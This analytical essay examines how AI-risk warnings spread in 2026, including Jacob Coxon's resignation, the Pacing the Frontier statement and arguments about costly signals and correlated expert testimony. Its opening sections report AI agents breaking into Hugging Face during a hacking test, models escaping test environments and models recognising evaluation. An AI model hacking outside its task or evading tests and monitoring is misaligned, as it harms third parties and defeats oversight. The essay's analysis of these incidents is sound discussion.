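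Security experts disagreed about whether "rogue" was the right word. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey says the agent did what OpenAI had asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, replies that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

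Scott Alexander answers Woodward's point in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* by arguing that misalignment was always going to look like this. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips, and it too does only what it was told.

These readings are largely compatible. Either better isolation or agents that respected the limits of their task would have stopped the attack. A weak barrier explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked another company. Anthropic's incidents help separate the two causes, because the models behaved differently even though the connection was open every time. The model that stopped may have done so partly by luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic reran the incident.

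Klonick was writing in July, and the August reports strengthened both sides. The agents' reasoning makes it hard to argue that they were only following instructions, while the missed alerts make OpenAI look more careless than she knew. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* adds that OpenAI did not by default monitor models under evaluation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company blamed alignment as much as security. *More on an Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* had already described a failure of supervision "on top of the misalignment".

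A more serious question is how far the incident generalizes. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. A test that tells agents to hack and gives them problems with no solution is an unusually strong provocation. Anthropic likewise thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use. But companies want agents to work for days on hard problems, and some of those problems will also be impossible.

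Other people dismissed the incident altogether, despite a police report and a confession. The journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, collected their arguments in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Some told him that it was a marketing stunt. Others said that a program without intentions is nothing to worry about, or that the models were copying science fiction in their training data. He replied that OpenAI gains little from looking unable to control its products, and that a company under attack won't care whether the attacker is sentient. These critics all answered him on one social network, so their views are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

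### Does a sign need to be undeniable?

Evidence can change people's minds without settling an argument. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that Yudkowsky's fears are right, and then learns of an incident that is twice as likely if they are right as if they are wrong. Her estimate rises to about 10%, and she can fairly say that the incident proved little. After five such incidents, her estimate is 63%, even though none of them was an unmistakable sign.

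This arithmetic is right only if each incident adds independent evidence. The break-ins of 2026 mostly happened in hacking tests with safeguards turned off, so the later ones should change her view less than the first. The mathematics results are mainly evidence about what AI can do, not about whether people can control it.

How much attention an incident gets also depends on more than its strength as evidence. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several earlier cases that drew little response. Between December 2025 and February 2026, for example, a hacker used Claude and ChatGPT to attack nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. In April, Anthropic disclosed that a model had escaped a test environment and posted on public websites, but the disclosure was deep inside a 244-page document. The essay suggests that the July incidents had more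 effect partly because they made a good story and the companies stressed their importance. This fits Grace's remark that Hawking's warning was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was. OpenAI's agents also showed more serious hacking skill, so presentation is not the whole explanation.

A defender of Yudkowsky could accept all of this. The researcher who has privately reached 63% knows that her colleagues have heard about the Hugging Face incident, but not what they made of it. They may have blamed a badly built test. If she will speak only alongside others, she has to guess how many of them have changed their minds, and an incident that is open to dispute gives each of them a reason to wait and see how the rest react.

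But this shows only that an arguable sign won't make everyone speak out at the same moment. An incident that makes many researchers slightly more worried will also make them slightly less comfortable staying silent, which lowers their thresholds in Kuran's model. Since small differences in thresholds can decide whether a wave happens, an incident that nobody finds conclusive could start a wave in one company but not in another. Nolan reports that the break-ins spooked many researchers inside the leading companies, and Marks cited them when he publicly backed Coxon in September.

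## What happened when AI insiders spoke out?

Some prominent scientists had gone public with their fears long before the break-ins of 2026. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 1,000 people signed it at first and over 30,000 eventually, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Very few of them ran a laboratory that could have paused. No leading company stopped training, and Musk had incorporated his own AI company earlier that month. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked technical detail, and the researchers who coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" said it distracted from harm that AI was already doing.

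At the beginning of May, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google. He had shared computing's highest prize for his work on neural networks, so he was harder to dismiss than most. He had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticize Google or its rivals while he still worked there. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, writes that Hinton left specifically to speak freely about the risks. His job had therefore kept him quiet, but probably not for long, because he had only recently stopped believing that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Like the people on Weber's street who put up umbrellas when it rains, he was responding to a change in circumstances rather than to other people.

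On May 30, 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center hoped the statement would open up discussion and "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the worst risks seriously. Signers did not have to give a probability, a date or a remedy, so a chief executive could sign without changing what their company did.

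Even so, from that day on, any employee of those companies who said that AI might kill everyone was repeating something their boss had signed. If employees had kept quiet mainly because they feared ridicule, many more should have spoken up that summer.

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". It eventually drew more than 100,000 signatures from an unusually mixed group that included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. They had signed the statement that required nothing of them, but neither of the two that called for a halt. Whether people sign therefore depends on what a statement would require of them, which makes signatures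 a poor guide to how worried they are.

### Pacing the Frontier

The largest public act by people inside the industry was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of fewer than 200 words with 1,171 signatures from employees of the leading AI companies. It came out in late July, about a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. By September 9, the number of signatures had passed 1,300, according to Nolan.

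Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it with several of his co-founders. The chief scientists of Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines also signed, as did the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, were near the top of the list, whereas the four then-current OpenAI employees who signed *A Right to Warn* two years earlier had all withheld their names.

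But they were also signing something much milder. The signers wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. Society might need "the option to buy time", but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the technical and political tools to slow everyone down together. So they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

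The signers did not ask anyone to slow down, propose a test result or date that should trigger a slowdown, say who would decide, or promise anything on behalf of their own companies. The statement does not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". A researcher who thought AI was going well, but wanted a way to slow it down just in case, could have signed without hesitation. ABC11 ran CNN's report under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which went further than the signers had.

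John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. After July, everyone in the industry could see that many senior colleagues thought a way of slowing down might be necessary, and knew that everyone else had seen it too. They still did not know how many of those colleagues thought AI might kill them.

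Seventy-six signers, about one in fifteen, added personal comments, and some of these went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that people must slow it down to survive. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace of progress "has been a shock", even after three years of measuring what AI can do. Stephanie Chan, also at Google, said that progress kept surprising her however often she revised her predictions. Gao, who had a job to lose, was openly expressing fear, while Rahtz and Chan were describing how their minds had changed.

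This fits Grace's gradual model well. A large group made a cautious remark together, and a smaller number used the occasion to say something stronger. Because the names came out together, nobody had to be the first employee to speak. The signers were still a minority, since Google and Meta each employ tens of thousands of people, though most of those employees do not build the most advanced models. Anthropic's staff also risked little by signing once their chief executive had, so their signatures are weaker evidence of private fear than they would have been if he had not signed.

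### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Six weeks later, a much more alarming message came from Coxon, an almost unknown 27-year-old who had studied mathematics at Cambridge. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, he had never spoken publicly about his fears, and his resignation was his first post on X. Most of those who had left AI companies with public warnings had worked on safety, but he had worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable. He had done this for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. NDTV mistakenly reported that he had spent all three years at Anthropic, but he told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had been there only four months and was leaving two months before his first shares vested.

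In seven messages, he accused both companies of racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI really believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", the app its staff use to chat. He thought preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He also urged researchers at the companies to ask for different conditions instead of keeping their heads down.

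The posts contained no new test result or secret incident. Coxon told Booth (2026), in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that no single breakthrough had made him leave. He had concluded that progress was speeding up and was not under control.

| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Monday, September 7 | Pachocki warns that the world is not ready for a rapid rise in AI |
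| Tuesday, September 8, about 4:45 p.m. | *The Wall Street Journal* publishes an article quoting Coxon |
| 5:04 p.m. | Coxon posts his first message |
| 6:27 p.m. | Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, writes that Coxon is correct |
| 9:42 p.m. | Jason Wolfe of OpenAI responds to Hubinger |
| About 11:20 p.m. | Samuel Marks of Anthropic posts his own thread in support |
| Wednesday, September 9, 9:15 a.m. | Anna Wang of Anthropic says that many of her peers share Coxon's view |
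| 2:24 p.m. | Drake Thomas of Anthropic writes that he and his colleagues are scared and that this is not marketing |
| Wednesday evening | Coxon explains his fears on CNN |
| Saturday, September 12 | Amodei publishes an essay on pacing AI development |
| Sunday, September 13 | Amodei tells CNN that he mostly agrees with Coxon |

Most of the posting times come from posts that Zeteo collected, converted from universal time. Copies of Coxon's first post are dated September 9 because they show the unconverted time. Marks's time comes from the number in his post's web address, in which X encodes the time of posting. Nolan dated the resignation to Monday, but September 8 was a Tuesday, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) puts the posts late that day. According to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the newspaper article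 appeared 18 minutes before the posts, and some critics took this as a sign that someone had organized the episode.

Hubinger answered 83 minutes after the first post and put the risk above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He later added that he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself. He said this self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. Wolfe would not put a number on extinction but called the current pace "frankly terrifying".

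Others soon joined in. Lichtenberg reports that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, and that his job had been to think about how to stop it.

Amodei responded five days after the resignation. As paddo quotes him, he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But they disagreed on what to do. In the essay he had published the day before, Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training or technical progress, while Coxon had said that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary.

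Coxon's first post got nearly nine-tenths of its 169 million views in the first two days. It had 86 million by Wednesday morning, according to Harding, in *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Us All,' Publicly Quits*, over 115 million later that day, according to Axios, and more than 150 million by Thursday afternoon, according to Forlini (2026). The count reached 169 million by Sunday, and Osterhout (2026), in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, gave the same figure two days later. Someone who scrolls past a post three times can add three views, so these are not counts of people, although Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight.

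Earlier resignations had drawn nothing like this response, although Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma both had better credentials on the subject than Coxon. Leike led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence until May 2024, when he left and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views. Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which drew about 1 million views in two days.

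### Had they believed it all along?

Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, another name for a wave of disclosure. The term fits only if the people who spoke out already held the view and spoke partly because others had done so.

Some of them had certainly held this fear for years. Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, and in 2019 he was the lead author of a well-known paper on how a trained AI system might develop aims of its own. Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023, and in September 2025 he publicly put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. We have only Wang's and Thomas's own word that their fear was not new.

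But this evidence creates a difficulty, because a published view was not hidden. When Booth mentioned that a critic had called Coxon a doomer, Coxon replied that people need only look at the chief executives' public statements. He didn't seem to notice that this weakened his claim that executives hide their fear. Open's *'AI could kill us all'* notes that nobody can independently verify his claim about what executives say in private.

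Both of his remarks can be true if people had been hiding how strongly they felt. In 2023 the signers listed extinction alongside pandemics as a risk that sensible people should manage. In 2026 Thomas wrote that he and his colleagues were "actually just fucking scared". Hubinger also admitted that Anthropic had no plan, which the public had not learned from the earlier statement. Insiders did disclose something new, but it was more about how afraid they were and the state of the work than about their belief that AI could be fatal.

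Coxon's interview also suggests that people were not hiding their fear from one another. He discussed leaving with many colleagues, who broadly agreed that the industry's course was very risky. He said people debated these risks openly at Anthropic but were more guarded at OpenAI, partly because more frequent leaks by staff there made frank discussion difficult. So there may have been some pluralistic ignorance at OpenAI, but probably little at Anthropic, where most of the people who backed him in public worked.

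He thought that fatalism kept his colleagues working. He described an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own small part of it safe. Embarrassment hardly comes into this account. People who already know that their colleagues are afraid need a reason to think that telling outsiders will do some good, rather than an alarm to reveal the fear.

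There is better evidence that people spoke because others had. Hubinger, Wang and Turner each attached one of Coxon's posts to their own, and Wolfe attached Hubinger's. Wolfe had presumably heard about the danger of AI before that evening, and he was responding to Hubinger rather than to a new fact about AI. Coxon, who spoke first, also lost the most. He gave up his job and his unvested shares, and *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) describes how people attacked him over his personal life and details of his account. His colleagues agreed with him without resigning, and after Amodei's interview it would have been awkward for Anthropic to punish anyone for saying what its chief executive had said on television.

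The order in which people spoke only loosely fits the theory, which predicts that those who come forward later have more to lose or feel less strongly. Wolfe was less sure than Hubinger, and Amodei, who had the most to lose, spoke last and agreed only in part. But Wang and Thomas spoke on the second day and were as blunt as anyone.

The wave was also small if we count speakers instead of readers. Zeteo found nine people who had raised the alarm within 72 hours, including Coxon and at least one other person who had already left the industry's labs. A complete list would be longer, because paddo mentions two more members of OpenAI's safety staff who said companies should slow down, but it would still be far shorter than the list of 1,300 people who had signed the July statement. Lambert, who works on AI outside the leading companies, thinks a substantial group of their employees share Coxon's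 views, but he is not sure they are a majority. Nobody knows how many of the others read the thread, disagreed and said nothing.

Even a small wave counts against Yudkowsky's prediction of lasting silence. Senior people at a leading company said plainly that their work might kill everyone. They did so without a sign that everyone accepted and, as far as anyone can tell, before AGI. Jensen Huang, who heads the chip company Nvidia, would dispute that timing, since he had just greeted OpenAI's new Astra model with the words "AGI has arrived".

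### Why this resignation spread

Coxon's colleagues had to decide to answer him, and then a very large audience had to care. An explanation can account for one of these without accounting for the other.

The July statement may have made it safer for his colleagues to answer. By September, an employee of any of the largest companies could point to someone senior who had publicly expressed worry about losing control of AI. Neither company had objected, and both had welcomed the idea of pacing. No such list existed when Sharma resigned in February. If thresholds work as Granovetter described, mild statements from more than 1,000 people would be enough to prompt some of those who were waiting to say something stronger.

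The timing fits this explanation, but there is little other evidence for it. Hubinger, Wang and Thomas did not mention the July statement in their posts. The statement also made a different opinion respectable, since people could sign it without believing that extinction was likely. The 2023 extinction statement should have done more to make Hubinger's claim safe to say, but no comparable burst of frankness from current employees followed it. Comparing companies would be a good test, because the July statement should have had the most effect where the most people signed. Most of the best-known replies came from Anthropic, but its staff were already more worried, and its chief executive would probably have tolerated the replies even without the statement.

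People may instead have spoken because their beliefs had changed. Coxon cited AI's recent results in mathematics and the attack on Hugging Face as reasons for his sense that things were speeding up and out of control. Marks also cited the break-ins. Hubinger said that AI was starting to improve itself sooner than his company had expected. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models and told them it had begun training a much more powerful one. The next day, Anthropic withdrew its earlier judgment that its own break-ins were mainly an operational failure.

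This explanation probably accounts for much of what happened that summer. To the extent that it does, the people who replied were each reacting to the same circumstances rather than to one another. Coxon said that he regretted his work, but that the world had looked very different three years earlier, and that it takes time to absorb emotionally that everything might go wrong. Someone in that position has partly changed their mind and partly admitted what they already knew, and may not be able to say how much of each.

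However, new evidence does not explain the timing of the replies. The Hugging Face break-in had already been public for seven weeks. Hubinger could have posted his estimate in July or August, when the evidence about the incidents came out, but he posted it 83 minutes after a colleague's resignation that contained no new evidence. Turner had left his job before the break-ins and did not cite them. The summer's events probably made people more willing to speak, and Coxon gave them an occasion to do so.

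People had warned about AI risk for years, but Lambert thinks the public only became receptive in 2026. The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem made people outside the industry wonder whether they should care about AI. Fear also makes a simple story that is hard to ignore. On the day of the resignation, former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast. Lambert thinks neither Coxon nor anyone else knew how far the posts would spread.

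Lichtenberg adds that Americans had turned against data centers, the huge buildings full of computers that AI requires. When Hinton left Google, hardly anyone objected to them. In three opinion trackers, opposition became a majority in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll did not think building data centers rapidly was good, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices.

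This is good evidence that the public was annoyed with AI companies, and people are probably happy to share an accusation against a company that annoys them. But people can dislike their electricity bills without fearing extinction. Opinion also probably didn't change enough between February and September to explain why Coxon's post got over a hundred times as many views as Sharma's.

Pachocki's warning is a better test of whether the public's mood was enough on its own. He was far more senior than Coxon and spoke to the same public one day earlier. He said the world was unprepared and that he expected companies to slow down voluntarily. The press reported his warning, but the response was nothing like the one Coxon got. Either the public was ready only for a blunter message, or it also needed something else, such as someone who had given up his job to deliver it.

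Coxon's warning also had public support from his colleagues, which Pachocki's lacked. paddo argues that earlier resignations met "silence from the building", whereas this time people inside the company answered and agreed. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, likewise stressed that the person responsible for the work had described its state on the record. After Hubinger's reply, outsiders no longer had to rely on the word of Coxon, a young man who had been at the company for four months.

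When Zeteo collected the posts, Hubinger's reply confirming Coxon's message had 40.2 million views, compared with 24.1 million for the message itself. The reply had more than six times as many views as Leike's resignation had ever received. It was probably the most widely read thing that a current employee of an AI company had written about the danger of the work.

Earlier resignations had drawn some response, though. In 2024, Altman replied to Leike within hours and wrote that "he's right we have a lot more to do". The difference in 2026 was that a colleague confirmed the most frightening part and gave a number. Prompt confirmation is also only one of the explanations, because Hubinger probably would not have written that reply if the year's events had not worried him, or if he had expected to lose his job for it.

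Luck may have mattered too. Lichtenberg points out that whether millions of people see a post can depend on which accounts happen to share it early or how X's software ranks it that hour. He connects this with what Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep encountering it. Such a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. The idea reasonably describes what happened among readers, but not Hubinger, who had thought about the subject for years and did not need a popular post to make it seem plausible.

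Knowing how many people had seen Coxon's first post by 6:27 p.m. on Tuesday would help separate these explanations. If it had already reached tens of millions, the public was ready and his colleagues joined something spreading without them. If it had reached only a few hundred thousand, Hubinger's reply deserves most of the credit. But the earliest published count is from the following morning, after both posts had circulated all night.

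## How much does a wave of expert warnings prove?

An expert can be sincerely frightened and still be wrong. Hubinger's post is good evidence of what Hubinger believes, but much weaker evidence that AI will kill anyone. Some critics of the September warnings thought the insiders were putting on a show, and others thought they were mistaken. Proof that an insider is sincere answers only the first group.

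### What a resignation costs

A costly signal is an act that is believable because it would not be worth doing for someone who didn't mean it. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where he showed that employers might pay graduates more even if their studies taught them nothing useful. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but if able people find it easier to earn a degree, a hard enough degree will put off everyone else.

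Quitting a job can work the same way. Suppose two researchers are each considering resigning with a public warning. One believes her work may kill people, and the other only wants attention.

| | Sincere researcher | Pretender |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fame and a new career | +$400,000 | +$400,000 |
| Value of no longer doing work she fears | +$800,000 | 0 |
| Shares given up | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
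| Total | +$200,000 | −$600,000 |

Only the sincere researcher resigns, so observers can infer that a person who resigns means it. If the shares were worth $300,000, both the sincere and the insincere researcher would resign, and observers would learn nothing about who was sincere. If the shares were worth $2 million, neither would resign. So as a company becomes more valuable, a resignation becomes more convincing, but the rarity of resignations becomes weaker evidence of how many researchers are afraid.

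Coxon does well on this test. Axios notes that others who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares. Coxon would have lost the later installments of his shares whenever he left, but if he had waited two months, until just before Anthropic went public, he could have kept the first. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had also criticized.

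He did gain fame, and with it a possible career in warning the public. But few people would want that career unless they believed the warning, so giving up his shares is good evidence that he meant what he said. It isn't evidence that he was right, since people have given up far more for false beliefs.

Anthropic's staff risked very little by signing *Pacing the Frontier* once their chief executive had signed, and some may have felt awkward about refusing. Hubinger risked more with his reply to Coxon, though he kept his job and his shares. He said publicly that his employer had no plan for aligning superintelligence while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, five days before Amodei said he mostly agreed with Coxon. Amodei risked less by agreeing because, as paddo points out, he published his agreement along with a plan to keep building.

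### Is the fear a sales pitch?

According to the marketing explanation, AI companies benefit from warning about their own products, so these warnings lack the credibility that statements against self-interest usually have. Investors who hear that a product might end the world also hear that it is extraordinarily powerful. Such warnings may also lead to rules that giant companies can afford to follow but start-ups can't. Anthropic's listing fits this explanation, because investors bought its shares in enormous quantities two months after its head of alignment research put the chance of extinction above 10%. Warnings are not a costly signal if a company with harmless products would profit just as much from making them.

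This is a good reason to discount what companies say about the dangers of their products, but it is a less convincing explanation of what their employees said in September. A salesman would say that the technology is dangerous and that his company can be trusted with it. Coxon said that neither of his employers was acting responsibly, and Hubinger said that his had no plan. Several of these people had also been worried before they had anything to sell. A company can profit from its employees' sincere fears, so evidence that Anthropic benefited would not show that anyone was pretending.

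The insiders replied that they would give up their money. Thomas's offer to burn his shares for a 1% better chance of survival implies only that he thinks the risk is at least one percentage point. Nearly any decent person would accept that trade, including one who thought the total risk was 2%. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would still burn their shares once the listing had made them rich.

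How they use the money will be better evidence. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, as a favorite of Anthropic executives and a likely channel for much of the new giving. Coefficient also funds global health and animal welfare, so a gift to it would not by itself show that the giver fears AI. An employee who gave most of her shares to research on controlling AI would send a much costlier signal than any post.

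### Ten experts or one

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 99. She asks ten experts, each of whom is twice as likely to be worried if the danger is real as if it isn't, and all ten are worried. How much this should raise her estimate depends on where the experts got their views.

| How the ten experts formed their views | New odds | New probability |
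|---|---|---|
| Each examined separate evidence | 1,024 to 99 | 91% |
| They belong to three groups, each relying on one source | 8 to 99 | 7.5% |
| All ten rely on the same source | 2 to 99 | 2% |

If ten experts warn about AI risk, and each independent judgment doubles the odds that the risk is serious, their warnings together multiply those odds by 1,024. But if all ten formed their view by reading and believing the same report, their warnings count as roughly one judgment, and the odds only about double.

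Most real groups of experts fall between these extremes, but even partial overlap in their errors greatly weakens the evidence from their agreement. If half of the variation in experts' errors comes from things they share, such as their training and their friends, the average of ten estimates is about as accurate as the average of 1.8 independent ones. The average of 1,300 estimates is still only as accurate as that of slightly fewer than two. Nobody has measured how much AI researchers' errors overlap, but a long list of signatures may be much weaker evidence than its length suggests. The number of people who saw Coxon's post is even weaker evidence.

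The example also assumes that the reader chose her ten experts before she knew their views, but the experts in September chose themselves. Several thousand workers would probably include ten who were very frightened even if AI were safe, so finding ten is less informative than surveying a random sample of their colleagues.

The insiders' reasons overlapped a good deal. Coxon and Marks both cited the break-ins, which anyone can read about, so a reader who has already taken them into account has no reason to count them again. Testimony adds most when the speaker knows something that outsiders don't. Hubinger would know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, and Anna Wang independently had reason to know that no viable scientific plan existed. Coxon could report from experience that models often recognize when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact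 of working with these AIs".

Neither Coxon nor anyone else has observed a superintelligence escaping control. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he expected that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. That is a forecast, and having worked at the company gives him less of an advantage in making it than in describing what he saw there.

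The day after Coxon's resignation, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. His view is more useful than another Anthropic employee's would be, because he no longer worked for an AI company and had spent decades in the field before he began to worry. But he knows the same arguments as Hubinger, so their similar estimates are not independent.

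### Who takes the job

Hiring can give a company a high share of worried employees even if nobody learns anything alarming there. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 young researchers are worried about AI. A company known for its interest in safety attracts 30% of the worried researchers and 5% of the other 900. It then has 30 worried employees and 45 who are not, so 40% of its staff are worried, compared with 10% of the researchers it could have hired. All of them made up their minds before their first day, but a journalist might wrongly conclude that seeing the technology up close had frightened them.

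Some people who work at AI companies were worried about AI before they joined. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy from the beginning of 2019, then left to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. When he announced the move, he discussed whether people focused on AI safety should work at the leading AI companies. He did not get his view of the danger from working at Anthropic, though it may still be well founded.

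Selection can work in the other direction too. Some people who fear AI refuse to build it, and others quit, while high pay attracts people who have never thought much about the risk. So the share of worried employees could understate how much people learn on the job that worries them. Surveying the same people before they join and again after a few years would help settle this. Until someone does, the most informative insiders are those who changed their minds on the job, such as the Google researchers who wrote in July that the pace of progress had shocked or surprised them.

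### Goertzel's case against Coxon

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Ben Goertzel (2026) applies this argument to Coxon. Goertzel founded SingularityNET, which is trying to build AGI, so he also has an interest in the outcome. He says the press described Coxon as a programmer who became alarmed by his work, but that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who took jobs at AI companies and later resigned with help from an organized network.

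The network he means is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Its longtermist wing holds that most of the good anyone can do lies in the far future, and that preventing human extinction is therefore unusually important.

| Goertzel's claim | How well it holds up |
|---|---|
| Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" | Specific and checkable, but says little about his views on AI |
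| Effective altruist funds had supported Newspeak House | Goertzel says only that it "reportedly" took the money |
| Coxon received $20,159 in 2022 from a scholarship program for people working on the long-term future | Goertzel relies on the Capital Research Center's reading of filings, and calls the exact figure "online gossip" |
| The money came from the movement's largest funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Semafor confirms that they launched Coefficient Giving, whose founders sympathized with the movement, but not that Coxon was paid |
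| 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, urged people to join AI companies and change them from within | It did recommend some such jobs, but this does not show why Coxon took his |
| Coxon timed his resignation for maximum effect | Partly supported, since he had arranged a newspaper article beforehand |

The scholarship matters most, because it would suggest that Coxon cared about such risks before he joined OpenAI. The claim is plausible but unproven.

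Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm with many AI safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews. One source said the firm had also booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that coincided with the announcement of Coxon's resignation. Coxon had denied working with outside organizations, so if the sources are right, he misled people about the help he had. Justin Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, alleges a much larger "premeditated effort" by political committees, charities and research groups to win support for a government slowdown. Such groups share donors and goals, but that does not show that they planned the resignation.

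Lambert suspects that Coxon told safety advocates about his plan shortly beforehand and asked them to spread the word, which Lambert considers normal practice. He calls this "opportunistic media coordination" and doubts that it was a mass political campaign. People who expect to be attacked often seek help with the press, whatever they believe. But if colleagues had also agreed in advance to support him, their quick replies would be weaker evidence of a spontaneous wave. Coxon had discussed leaving with many of them, but it is unknown whether he had asked any of them to respond.

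Effective altruism's ties to Anthropic are also disputed. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days who now denies any link to it.

If Goertzel is right about everything, Coxon's sincerity is harder to doubt, because he was worried before he had a salary or shares to protect. Goertzel himself says the fear "seems heartfelt". His account is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that the warning was marketing. It also fits the idea of a wave of disclosure.

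But readers who thought Coxon was a neutral engineer whose work had converted him should give his forecast less weight. He would be one more member of a group whose views they had already heard, and he should have told them so. His account of what his colleagues believe would lose less credibility, because several of them confirmed it. His past doesn't affect whether AI is dangerous, and someone who enters a field because they fear a danger can still assess it competently.

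### Sceptics of the estimates

Lambert accepts that Coxon and the colleagues who agree with him are sincere, but he thinks they are wrong. In September 2026 he said the chance of complete extinction was so low that it "isn't worth discussing". He takes other dangers seriously, such as biological threats and AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure.

Lambert's main objection is to the argument for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI still. The insiders reason that AI already speeds up research and exceeds people in some fields, so it will come to exceed them in all the fields that matter. Lambert thinks this neglects the human decisions that slow research down, including how a company divides its computing power among projects. He also expects AI to stay uneven, with superhuman skill in mathematics and programming but serious weaknesses in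 intuition and creativity. He therefore predicts "lossy self-improvement", in which AI helps to develop better AI but with much smaller returns than the insiders expect. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ten weeks later is consistent with his view, because he had already granted that AI was superhuman at mathematics.

Lambert also thinks that working at these companies distorts people's judgment. He and his friends elsewhere agree that the staff, especially at Anthropic, work with "a religious energy". Coxon gave this some support when he told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. But Lambert's friends also talk to one another, so their agreement should count for less, for the same reason as the insiders'.

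The insiders' best credential is that they foresaw how capable AI would become. Lambert concedes that they have been "right again and again" and did better than he could have. Their record is some reason to trust their predictions about what AI will be able to do next, but less reason to trust their predictions that AI will kill people. Those also depend on what AI systems will aim at and whether anyone can stop them, and the insiders' record doesn't test their judgment on either question.

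If Lambert is right about the returns, self-improvement will be slower and people will have longer to learn how to control superintelligence, but they will still need to learn how. His argument counts most against estimates with short deadlines, such as Hubinger's 10% within a decade.

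## Did companies and governments act once the concern was public?

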